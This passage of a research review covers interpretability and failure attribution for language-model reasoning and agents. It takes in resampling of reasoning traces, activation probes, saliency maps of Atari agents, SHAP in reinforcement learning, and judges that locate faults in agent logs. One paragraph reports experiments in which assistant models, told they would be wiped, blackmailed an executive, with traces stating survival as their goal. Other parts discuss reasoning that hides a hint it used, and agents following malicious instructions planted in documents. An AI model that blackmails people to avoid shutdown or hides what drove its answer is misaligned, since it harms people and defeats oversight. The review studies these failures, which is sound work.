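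The sentences that did change the decision were less obvious. The model's remark that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the "yes" rate by 7.5 percentage points for one résumé. Its mention that another applicant was bilingual lowered the rate by 5.9 points. Most effects were smaller, which suggests that the decision usually built up over many sentences.

In a different experiment, four models played an office assistant that learns from company emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some traces that led to blackmail contained statements such as "My primary goal is survival." Removing these statements hardly changed the rate of blackmail, even though they appear to give the motive. They also disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, fewer than any other type of sentence. Plans had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues don't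 regard this as proof that self-preservation played no part, because a model could have such a goal without stating it.

They also compared sentences that the model produced on resampling with sentences written by hand or taken from other traces. In the blackmail scenario, inserting an outside sentence that expressed doubt or ethical concern usually had little effect on the outcome, while some of the model's own sentences eliminated blackmail. Methods that edit a trace can therefore give misleading results, since the model may ignore or correct text that it would not have written. The pattern did not hold on mathematics problems, where the model carried on as before after 9% of handwritten insertions and 32% of insertions of its own sentences.

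### What each method can claim

Resampling takes a lot of compute. The traces in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. At 100 continuations per sentence, one such trace requires about 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million generated tokens if each resampled trace is about as long as the original. AttriCoT would need around 150 forward passes over existing text.

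| Method | What the score describes | What stays fixed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE | A prompt sentence's total share of the answer, added up over routes through the trace | The whole trace | Always gives the prompt full credit |
| AttriCoT | The direct effect of one unit on the likelihood of a later one | The rest of the trace | Misses repeated information |
| Resampling | The effect of a sentence on which answers the model reaches | The text before the sentence | Needs many continuations |

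CAGE or a faster related method best suits a user who has one response and wants to know which parts of the prompt to check. AttriCoT suits someone looking for the source of a particular step. Only resampling supports a claim such as "without this step, the model would probably have decided differently". The choice of method matters more for agents, where the gap between a cause and an action can be much longer.

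A misleading hint is a hard case for all of these methods. Macar and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They selected 40 traces in which the model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

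The hint evidently influenced the answer through the wording of the reasoning. The gradual rise alone is weak evidence for this, since a model tends to move toward B as it reads more of any trace that ends in B. Better evidence is that the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. An attribution method would have to add up many tiny effects to find the hint, and a threshold that hides weak links would remove them.

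### Written reasoning and hidden computation

All these methods treat a model's reasoning as a chain of sentences. But a model also carries information forward in its activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token, and some of that information may never appear in what it writes. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites two experiments that show this gap. In one, when reasoning models had demonstrably used a hint, they mentioned it only 25–39% of the time. In the other, models often reached the same answer after researchers had corrupted or shortened their reasoning.

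A probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, is one way to look for an answer the model hasn't written yet. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes one for yes-or-no questions. It averages the activations at the last token before the reasoning starts, separately for questions the model later answers "yes" and questions it later answers "no". The difference between the averages is a direction, $w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$. If the activations for new questions point along $w$ when the model later answers "yes" and away from it when the model answers "no", the answer could be read from the activations before the reasoning started.

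A probe that can read a model's answer from its activations may be detecting something other than a decision, such as a feature of the question that makes "yes" likely or, late in a trace, the word the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) addresses the second possibility by separating signals of the final answer from signals of the text about to be written. Changing the activations is a stronger test than reading them. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from activations whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activations along the direction their probe had found, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark.

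When the researchers flipped the model's decision by adding a vector to its activations, the written reasoning often justified the new decision. The vector appears nowhere in the text, so an attribution restricted to the text would instead credit those justifications or the parts of the prompt they mention.

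## Saliency maps of game-playing agents

Researchers made saliency maps of agents years before language-model agents with tools became common. These earlier agents were neural networks that learned Atari video games by reinforcement learning, playing repeatedly and adjusting to collect more reward. Such an agent follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state of the game. The agent's return is the total reward it collects from a given moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less.

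People used saliency maps to explain what game-playing agents were trying to do. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested three of these explanations by changing the games. The tests supported none of the three as stated, although one map had correctly highlighted something the agent used.

### Blurring a game frame

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced one of the methods that Atrey and colleagues tested. It blurs a small area of the current frame, runs the network again, and measures how much the output changes. The saliency of position $(i,j)$ at time $t$ is

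$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac12\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2$$

where $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the current frame blurred around $(i,j)$, and $\pi_u$ gives the logits, one for each action. If the blur covers the ball in Pong, the network becomes less certain where the ball is. The frames measure 80 by 80 pixels and the method blurs around every fifth pixel in each direction, so one map takes 256 blurred copies.

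These agents have a second output, the critic, which estimates the expected return, or how well the agent is likely to do. Repeating the calculation with the critic's estimate gives a second map, which shows the areas that affect that estimate.

The formula adds up the changes in all the logits, so a bright area doesn't show which action it favours. An area can even be bright without affecting the agent's behaviour, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged but still produces a positive score. In a game with four actions, for example, a blur that raises each logit by 1 gets a score of 2. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they produced sharper maps than probabilities did.

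### From heatmaps to stories

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and destroys many bricks quickly. In one game, the far left of the wall stayed bright on the critic's map for 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had entered a "tunneling mode". In Pong, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. The researchers took this as evidence that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that beat this particular opponent.

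Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers for similar interpretations and found 46 claims in 11 of them. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus. Forty (87%) also used the map to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three (7%) came with further experimental evidence.

Some of the claims would be hard to test. One paper described an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest as having "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Another cited a shift in saliency from the cars to the display that counts down to the goal as evidence that an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance."

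### Changing the game instead of the pixels

To make such stories testable, Atrey and colleagues wrote each one as a claim that certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. In the Breakout story, the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, which leads it to steer the ball towards the tunnel.

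They then changed the state of the game with ToyBox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets researchers move objects or alter the score. The game draws a new frame from the altered state, whereas blurring creates a frame that the game would never produce. They trained agents to play two games and repeated the tests with gradient maps, blur-based maps and maps that mask whole objects.

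In Breakout, researchers shifted the wall of bricks sideways. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed bright on the saliency map wherever it was. Instead, it became fainter when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. Neither moving the ball and paddle as well nor mirroring the whole scene restored the original pattern.

This is good evidence that the agent has no general concept of a tunnel. But the agent could still have learned to aim at a tunnel in the one place where it usually digs. The test can't rule this out, because it measured saliency in the altered frames and not where the agent sent the ball.

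The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the reward, usually because the agent died earlier. The size of the effect varied, but the saliency of the score hardly changed.

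So the agent did depend on the score display, as the map suggested. But the map didn't show what the agent used the score for, or which changes would do the most harm. On the object-based maps, changes in saliency correlated with changes in reward at only 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, but its table lists three of the four as significant. The p-values match a calculation that treats 1,000 consecutive moments of play as independent, so they are weak evidence either way.

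For the last test, Atrey and colleagues started from the impression that enemies became brighter as they approached the player. This would fit an agent that watches for nearby enemies in order to avoid them. They measured the correlation between distance and saliency during normal play, then moved the enemies themselves. These are the results for the blur-based maps, where a negative number means that closer enemies were brighter:

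| Enemy | Normal play | Enemy moved by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The paper's claim that the relationship is absent even in normal play is too strong for these maps. There was a modest correlation for every enemy, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers set the distance themselves. Something else that varied during play, such as the enemies' location on the board, may have produced it. Someone who only watched the maps could not have discovered this.

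### One frame and a plan

A story such as "the agent is digging a tunnel" describes a plan that covers many actions, but the saliency formula contains only the logits for the current frame and its blurred copies. Suppose two Breakout agents produce the same logits for all of these frames, but in later frames one sends the ball into the tunnel and the other doesn't. Their maps of the current frame will be identical because the maps don't cover the later states in which the agents act differently.

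The critic's map does concern the future, but it compresses the future into one number. The return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where $R_{t+k+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t+k$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward of 1 for the next action contributes as much as a reward of 4 two steps later. A bright area on the critic's map affects the estimated total, but the map doesn't show which reward the agent expects or when.

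### SHAP and the return

Newer work often uses SHAP instead of saliency maps. As *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, researchers usually treat the policy as the model, the state as its input and the action as its output. They can calculate SHAP values for every state in an episode and combine them, but each value still explains a single action.

An input that strongly affects an agent's actions may have little effect on its success. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, 2024) compared the two effects in six simulated control tasks, five with robots that had to move forward and one with a lunar lander. The inputs were quantities such as joint angles and speeds. The researchers ranked the inputs by average SHAP value, then replaced one at a time with its average and ran the agent for 100 episodes.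 If SHAP identifies the inputs the agent needs, hiding a higher-ranked input should lower the return more, so SHAP value and return should be negatively correlated.

| Task | Correlation between SHAP importance and return |
|---|---|
| Swimmer | −0.909 |
| Lunar lander | −0.829 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | −0.687 |
| Ant (four legs) | −0.557 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.530 |
| Hopper (one leg) | −0.036 |

The one-legged Hopper did badly whichever input was hidden, including those with low SHAP importance. Unlike a swimming robot, a hopping one can fall over and end the episode, so a small error in an action can be enough to end it, even if the input that caused the error normally has little influence. When the researchers trained new Hopper agents without one of the inputs, most reached a return of around 3,000, compared with 3,660 for the original. Most of the inputs were thus essential to the original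 agent but not to the task. Some of the drop in performance may also come from off-distribution inputs, since the average joint angle that replaces a hidden one may not fit the other current readings.

Chaduvula and colleagues cite this study for the limits of SHAP as a causal explanation, but Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that SHAP is a valuable tool because the correlation was clear in most tasks. They advise caution with the importance scores and warn against reading too much into a sudden jump in a SHAP value during an episode. SHAP values add up to the difference between the current action and the average action, so when the action changes abruptly, some of the values must change too.

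SHAP can also explain the return directly. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates three things that earlier work often mixed up: the agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and a prediction of the outcome. Its example is a self-driving car that passes two junctions, each with a sign giving the direction and distance to the destination. At the first junction, both turns lead there by equally long routes, but at the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The car loses 1 point for each action and gains 10 for arriving.

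To hide part of a sign, the method averages the policy over the states that the car actually visits and that match the visible part. Either the direction or the distance is enough to identify the junction, so the two always share the credit equally:

| What the score explains | Each part of the first sign | Each part of the second sign |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
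| Expected return | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction of the return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

With the second sign hidden, the car turns at random and gets a return of either 9 or −1, an average of 4. Showing the sign raises the return from 4 to 9, so each half of the sign gets 2.5 of the credit. The first sign changes the car's behaviour just as much but gets no credit for the return. A map of the action alone would make the two signs look equally important.

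This method takes later rewards into account, but it hides information only in the state it is explaining and leaves the policy unchanged everywhere else. It therefore measures what the sign contributes at this junction, not how a series of signs guides the whole trip. Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. Beechey and colleagues describe a four-by-four Minesweeper board, with about 175,000 states, as close to the feasible limit. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents a faster approximation designed to handle dependencies between steps.

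### Explanations that cover later steps

Another approach is to break the expected return down by time. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, train a separate predictor to estimate what will happen at each future step if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, O_h(s,a)$$

Here $Q$ is the expected return and $O_h$ is the expected reward $h$ steps later. The same method can predict the probability of an event, such as running out of fuel.

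They tested it on a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and sometimes loses fuel in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the predictor forecast a pickup after four or five steps and a drop-off after nine or ten. With 9 units, it forecast that the taxi would refuel first and reach the passenger after about 18 steps. A heatmap might have marked the fuel level as important in both cases, but it wouldn't have shown that having one less unit of fuel changed the plan.

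The predictions were accurate on average, but the largest error in an event's probability was about 0.28 for actions the taxi chose and 0.78 for actions it didn't choose. The larger error matters because Ruggeri and colleagues also use the method to explain why the taxi preferred one action to another, which requires a prediction for the rejected action.

The taxi's timeline shows what the agent is likely to do but doesn't attribute it to parts of the input. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) combines a timeline with attribution. It modifies the agent's own reward estimator to predict each of the next $N$ rewards separately, which makes it possible to measure how important an input feature is at different points in the future. *TalkToAgent* (2025) keeps the two separate, offering feature importance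 for a single action and a breakdown of expected reward over time.

### The case for saliency maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues recommended using saliency maps to find hypotheses and then testing them by experiment, rather than abandoning the maps. Greydanus and colleagues had already shown that the maps can be useful in this role. They trained some agents on frames with extra pixels at the top that revealed an expert's next move, and others on frames where these pixels were random. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly showed which ones relied on the hints.

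They also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind and asked which had the more robust strategy. The share who correctly chose the agent without useful hints rose from 35.5% to 58.1% when the videos included saliency maps. The students saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may come from watching twice. But their written answers suggest the maps helped, since many said they had changed their minds because the other agent focused on "the green dots".

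The hint pixels were an easy case because the researchers already knew the right answer and only had to check whether the agent used a certain part of the screen. For agents whose reasons nobody knows, *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) proposes testing explanation methods on a simulated Atari console whose workings are fully known.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that saliency can be more than an exploratory tool if researchers measure how it changes over the course of training. This makes the evidence less dependent on a few striking frames, but it doesn't solve the problem seen in Amidar, where saliency maps highlighted the score whether or not the agent was playing well.

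One of the three tested claims in the survey by Atrey and colleagues shows how a map can lead to a useful experiment. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their visualisations that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions instead of learning to look for food. They placed an extra pellet next to a route the agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it.

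## Explaining the failures of an airline booking agent

Unlike an Atari agent, which chooses among a few buttons, an airline booking agent reads a customer's request, searches for flights, changes reservations through the airline's software, and has to remember what it has already done. Chaduvula and colleagues compared two ways of explaining such an agent, using either attribution or a language model that reads the log of a run and marks the agent's faults. They conclude in their abstract that attribution methods "cannot be applied reliably to diagnose execution-level failures". Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because they never applied an attribution method to the agent's own model.

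### Two job-posting classifiers

Chaduvula and colleagues started with a task that suits attribution, deciding whether a job posting is for an IT job. They used two classifiers, a logistic regression on word frequencies and a small neural network. They made small changes to the input and measured how stable the ranking of words by attribution was. The rank correlation was 0.86 for the logistic regression and 0.61 for the network. The SHAP scores made sense. "Software" pushed a posting towards IT, "accounting" pushed it away, and the ambiguous word "development" had almost no effect.

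The abstract gives only the 0.86. A logistic regression adds up one term per word, so it is about the easiest model to explain with one score per word. The two figures also show only that the explanations were fairly stable, which doesn't make them faithful to the classifier. A method that ranked words alphabetically would be perfectly stable, but its rankings would have no connection to how the classifier works.

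### Fifty airline tasks

The airline tasks came from TAU-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs, and the agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini. Software recorded every tool call and its result. A second model, GPT-5, then read each log without being told whether the run had succeeded, and marked whether each of six kinds of fault was present:

| Fault | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs | Success rate with the fault | Success rate without it |
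|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions don't fit the customer's goal | 0.632 | 0.419 | 0.520 | 0.720 |
| Faulty state tracking | 0.526 | 0.194 | 0.375 | 0.735 |
| Invalid tool call | 0.316 | 0.452 | 0.700 | 0.567 |
| Wrong choice of tool | 0.263 | 0.290 | 0.643 | 0.611 |
| Error not noticed or not repaired | 0.684 | 0.677 | 0.618 | 0.625 |
| Plan abandoned or incoherent | 0.211 | 0.129 | 0.500 | 0.643 |

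Faulty state tracking means that the agent's picture of the situation no longer matches reality, for example because it is working from an outdated constraint. This fault was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. According to the abstract, it "reduces success probability by 49%", which is a relative drop from 0.735 to 0.375, or 36 percentage points in absolute terms. The word "reduces" is too strong, since harder tasks could cause both the faulty tracking and the failure. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the analysis mainly supports correlational conclusions.

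The shares in the table imply 19 failures and 31 successes. For instance, faulty state tracking appeared in 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones. But the paper's overall results list 22 failures and 28 successes, with no explanation for the difference. If the analysis counted three failed runs as successes, faulty state tracking would have occurred in 45–59% of failures and 11–21% of successes, so it would still be more common in failed runs.

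The numbers are small, however. An exact test on the 10 and 6 runs gives a p-value of about 0.03, or about 0.16 after correcting for the six faults in the comparison. State tracking could plausibly be this agent's main weakness, but 50 runs aren't enough to establish that.

Chaduvula and colleagues also describe these failures as gradual, with small inconsistencies building up until a final tool call goes wrong. The numbers can't show this, because each label covers a whole run and doesn't record when the fault began.

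### Thirty-three web tasks with two successes

The second set of tasks came from AssistantBench, which asks an agent to find information on the web. Here the agent used GPT-4.1 and a browser. It succeeded on 2 of 33 tasks (6.1%), yet the paper gives its accuracy as 17.39%. Partial credit for incomplete answers could explain the gap, but the paper doesn't say where the figure comes from.

Only two runs succeeded, so the comparison between failed and successful runs means very little. The judge marked a wrong choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. Chaduvula and colleagues call this fault decisive and report the ratio of its frequency in failures to its frequency in successes as infinite. But even if the fault had nothing to do with the outcome, two runs chosen at random from the 33 would both be free of it 29% of the time. Chaduvula and colleagues also describe poor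 adherence to a plan as a hard blocker, based on a single run.

### SHAP on the judge's labels

To compare attribution with the judge's labels, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to six binary numbers, one per fault. They then trained a logistic regression to predict success from these numbers and applied SHAP to the regression:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{1-P(\text{success})} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{6} w_j x_j, \qquad \phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar x_j)$$

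Here $x_j$ is 1 if the run has fault $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\bar x_j$ is the share of runs with that fault, $w_j$ is the fault's weight in the regression, and $b$ is a constant. SHAP reduces to the second formula for a linear model when it treats the inputs as independent.

The paper ranks the faults by the average size of $\phi_j$, ignoring its sign. For a fault that occurs in a share $p$ of runs, this average equals $2p(1-p)\,|w_j|$, so it depends on how common the fault is as well as on its weight. The last column below works backwards from the published values to the weights, assuming that SHAP used the same 50 runs for its averages:

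| Fault | Average size of SHAP value | Runs with the fault | Implied size of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions don't fit the goal | 0.473 | 25 | 0.95 |
| Faulty state tracking | 0.422 | 16 | 0.97 |
| Invalid tool call | 0.415 | 20 | 0.86 |
| Wrong choice of tool | 0.122 | 14 | 0.30 |
| Error not repaired | 0.115 | 34 | 0.26 |
| Plan abandoned | 0.090 | 8 | 0.33 |

Poor fit with the customer's goal comes first in the published ranking only because it was present in exactly half the runs, and $2p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 1/2$. State tracking has the same weight. Invalid tool calls rank third and were more common in successful runs. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that agents that trigger this label may be attempting more complex tool use and making errors they can recover from.

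SHAP adds almost nothing to the labels for a single run. Faulty state tracking gets the same score, about −0.66, in all 16 runs that had it, although 10 of them failed and 6 succeeded. The score can't show when the agent lost track of a passenger or whether it corrected the mistake, because no method could recover this from six binary numbers.

The paper presents the result as a contrast between attribution, which finds broad patterns, and reading the log, which finds what went wrong in a particular run. But the judge read the entire log, while SHAP received only a six-number summary of the judge's verdicts. The experiment shows that attribution over such a summary can't locate a fault within one run. It doesn't show that attribution over the words or steps of the log would fail.

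Chaduvula and colleagues are more moderate in the body of the paper than in the abstract. They write that LIME or SHAP can be informative for a single step if the explanation also includes the tools the agent could have chosen, the state it was in, and some way to combine the steps. They propose packaging an explanation with its supporting log entries and reliability checks, such as replaying the run.

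### Closed models and what remains possible

OpenAI offers o4-mini and GPT-4.1 only as a service, so outside researchers can send and receive text but can't compute gradients or read attention weights. They therefore couldn't use saliency maps, Integrated Gradients or attention tracing on these agents. This is a practical objection to the methods, not evidence that they give wrong answers, and it applies to most of the strongest commercial models.

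LIME and leave-one-out don't need access to the inside of a model. A researcher could take a failed booking, remove or correct one earlier tool result, and let the agent continue from there. Repeating this several times for each change would separate its effect from ordinary variation between runs. The 50 airline runs cost \$11.36, or about 23 cents each, so 32 altered versions of one failed run would have cost only roughly \$7.

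Another option was to run the same tasks with an open-weight model. That would have provided gradients, attention weights and the probability of each action, which other researchers have used to score the earlier parts of a run.

### Failures between components

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that even a perfect explanation of every model output would be insufficient. They accept that existing methods work well for individual parts of an agentic system, such as a vision model that reads the screen, but argue that it is difficult to combine those explanations to find out why the whole system failed.

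In their example, a vision model makes a mistake at step $t$ that limits the agent's reasoning at step $t+2$, affects its choice of tool at $t+4$, and leads to a visible failure at $t+7$. As with the wrong running time in the film example, an explanation of the last step can miss the original mistake.

Zhu and colleagues describe two more problems. First, a saliency map marks pixels, attention weights mark tokens, and a log lists actions, so an engineer has no common scale for deciding whether the pixels or the tool call mattered more. Second, when a system handles requests from many users at once, a failure may come from competition for shared resources rather than a decision by the agent.

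They also argue that SHAP fails when its "features" are the components of the system. SHAP has to evaluate the system with every possible subset of components, but an agent without perception or without tools doesn't work. Suppose a system succeeds only if perception, planning, reasoning and tool use are all present. Of the 16 possible subsets, 15 score 0 and the full system scores 1. SHAP then gives each component a quarter of the credit, which is mathematically correct but doesn't help anyone find a fault.

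This objection is weaker if an engineer replaces components instead of removing them. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of tasks with an old planner and an old tool-caller, 30% with only a new planner, 40% with only a new tool-caller, and 60% with both. SHAP assigns 15 points of the improvement to the planner and 25 to the tool-caller. Every combination is a working agent, and the result would help someone decide where to invest. But it is an average over many tasks, so it doesn't explain why a particular booking failed.

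*Position*, a paper by Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, presents an argument rather than an experiment. It develops the argument into a framework called ATLIS, which combines five layers of explanation with five stages of a system's deployment. Lightweight monitoring runs all the time and triggers deeper analysis when something looks wrong. The case study concerns a system for referring patients to palliative care whose decisions begin to drift. The framework traces the drift to how the system weights its memory and passes information between components. This is a plausible example of a failure that no single output would reveal, but the slides don't include results from SHAP or a saliency map on the same case.

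### Adapting LIME and SHAP

Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, a review of trust and security in systems with several agents. They write that LIME and SHAP can be adapted to explain an agent's decisions. A feature could be one part of the agent's context or a message from another agent, and its score would measure how much it influenced the agent's next action. They also suggest removing or changing one agent's contribution and seeing how the collective result changes.

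The first proposal is reasonable for one decision. For example, when an agent follows a malicious instruction in a document, tests of ContextCite, a descendant of LIME, suggest that it will usually find the instruction. The proposal is less convincing for a complete run. Later in the same review, Raza and colleagues write that LIME fails to capture dependencies between agents and that SHAP scores are difficult to combine when agents have different contexts. They describe the existing multi-agent versions of SHAP as complex and lacking a standard framework.

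The disagreement with Zhu and colleagues is therefore smaller than it appears. Both sides accept that attribution can explain a component's decision and doubt that it can explain the system. Raza and colleagues surveyed 180 studies but ran no benchmark, so neither side tested its view. The sources also aren't independent, because Shaina Raza co-wrote the optimistic review, the ICML contribution, and the paper by Chaduvula and colleagues, which is the only one in this group with measurements.

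### How often a judge finds the faulty step

If attribution can't locate a fault, the obvious alternative is to have a language model look for it in the log. Chaduvula and colleagues say this approach consistently locates breakdowns, but they didn't compare the model's findings with faults that people had marked. Other researchers have made that comparison, with discouraging results.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Software had assembled most of these systems automatically. The other runs came from Magentic-One, a system built by hand whose logs are much longer. For each run, three experts identified the agent responsible and the decisive error. In symbols, the decisive error in a failed run $\tau$ is at step

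$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

Here $\tau^{(t)}$ is the same run with the action at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match, and $Z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. It isn't necessarily the first mistake, since the agents may recover from that one.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o as a judge on this dataset, Who&When. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the error. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time.

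In the automatically assembled systems, where runs had at most ten steps, a random guess found the right step 19% of the time. The judge that read the whole log did worse, finding it 12.5% of the time when it knew the correct answer to the task and 13.5% when it didn't. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods were right close to 0% of the time.

The judges did better when a rough answer was enough. On the hand-built system, the judge that read everything came within five steps of the error in 43% of runs. All three methods also correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. Like SHAP on the six labels, the judges were therefore more useful for finding broad patterns than for explaining a single run. This gives some support to the aggregate comparisons by Chaduvula and colleagues, as long as their judge's errors aren't biased towards particular faults.

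Newer models do better, but not when they simply read a long log. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, the model that Chaduvula and colleagues used as their judge. When GPT-5 read the whole log at once, it found the right step in 15.9% of the automatically assembled runs and 3.4% of the hand-built ones. The paper's proposed method raised those figures to 47.6% and 24.1%. It first maps how the steps depend on one another, then has a language model estimate how correcting a step would change the outcome.

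Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 5.5. When simply asked to read the whole log, the model named the right agent in 65.8% of all runs and the right step in 28.3%. On the 58 hand-built runs, it found the right step in only 2. It found the right step in 17 of them with A2P, a prompt that also gives the model the whole log at once but guides its reasoning. Much of the poor performance on long logs therefore seems to come from the prompt.

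The paper's method, CoLFA, starts from the final result and works backwards. It follows handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that reappear, then shows the judge the steps this turns up in detail. This raised step accuracy over all 184 runs to 46.2%. On LongRCA, a set of 1,140 runs that average 156 steps, CoLFA found the exact step in at most 23.6% of cases, compared with at most 1.4% for reading the whole log at once.

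### GPT-5 on failed shopping tasks

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) is the closest check on the airline study. It covers 39 failed runs from the retail half of TAU-bench, in which an agent cancels orders, arranges returns and answers product questions. Annotators marked the first failure from which the agent didn't recover and assigned it to one of nine categories. Three annotators agreed closely on the categories in a test on 30 runs.

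GPT-5 found this step in 29.9% of the runs and chose the right category in 30.8%. Always choosing the most common category would have scored slightly higher, at 33.3%. That category covers cases where the agent lacked information about what the customer wanted. Barke and colleagues report accuracy by category for two versions of their system, and neither recognised any of these cases.

The task differs from the one in the airline study, where the judge only had to mark whether each fault occurred anywhere in the run, so the two error rates may differ. But if a judge never detects one kind of fault, collecting more runs won't fix the problem, and a SHAP ranking based on its labels will miss that fault too.

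Barke and colleagues improved the judge's results by giving it evidence. Their system, AgentRx, derives rules from the tool descriptions, the company's policy and the run so far, then checks each step against them. In one run, the agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a rule that counted the options in the tool's response and recorded that the number didn't match. Given a list of such violations, the judge found the right step in 42.7% of the retail runs, and the best version chose the right category in 47%.

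Even real violations can mislead a judge. In a Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent wrongly believed it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on that belief. The judge instead blamed a safety filter that blocked the system much later, at step 51. Zhu and colleagues raise this problem about explanations of single outputs, but it occurred here even though the judge read the whole log.

| Test | Judge and method | Right agent | Right step |
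|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | GPT-4o, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Claude Sonnet 5.5, whole log at once | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Who&When | Claude Sonnet 5.5 with CoLFA | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA | GLM-5.3-Flash with CoLFA | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| TAU-bench retail | GPT-5 alone | one agent only | 29.9% |
| TAU-bench retail | GPT-5 with AgentRx | one agent only | 42.7% |

### Checking the tests of the judges

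Some benchmarks make judges look better than they are. To avoid the cost of annotation, researchers often take a successful run and insert an error at a known step. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that this can reveal where the error is. In 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, the inserted error was almost always the last step with any written reasoning. A rule that picked that step was right 99.7% of the time without reading any of the text. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, with no special training for the task, scored between 56% and 59%.

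Small models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%. But they had largely learned to find where the reasoning stopped, so their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.

Natural failures are a fairer test than inserted errors. On 55 natural failures from another benchmark, GPT-4.1 identified the first faulty turn in only 54.5% of cases. A classifier that saw only the words of one turn at a time had beaten GPT-4.1 on inserted errors, but it scored 20% here, so GPT-4.1 was evidently using the context of the run.

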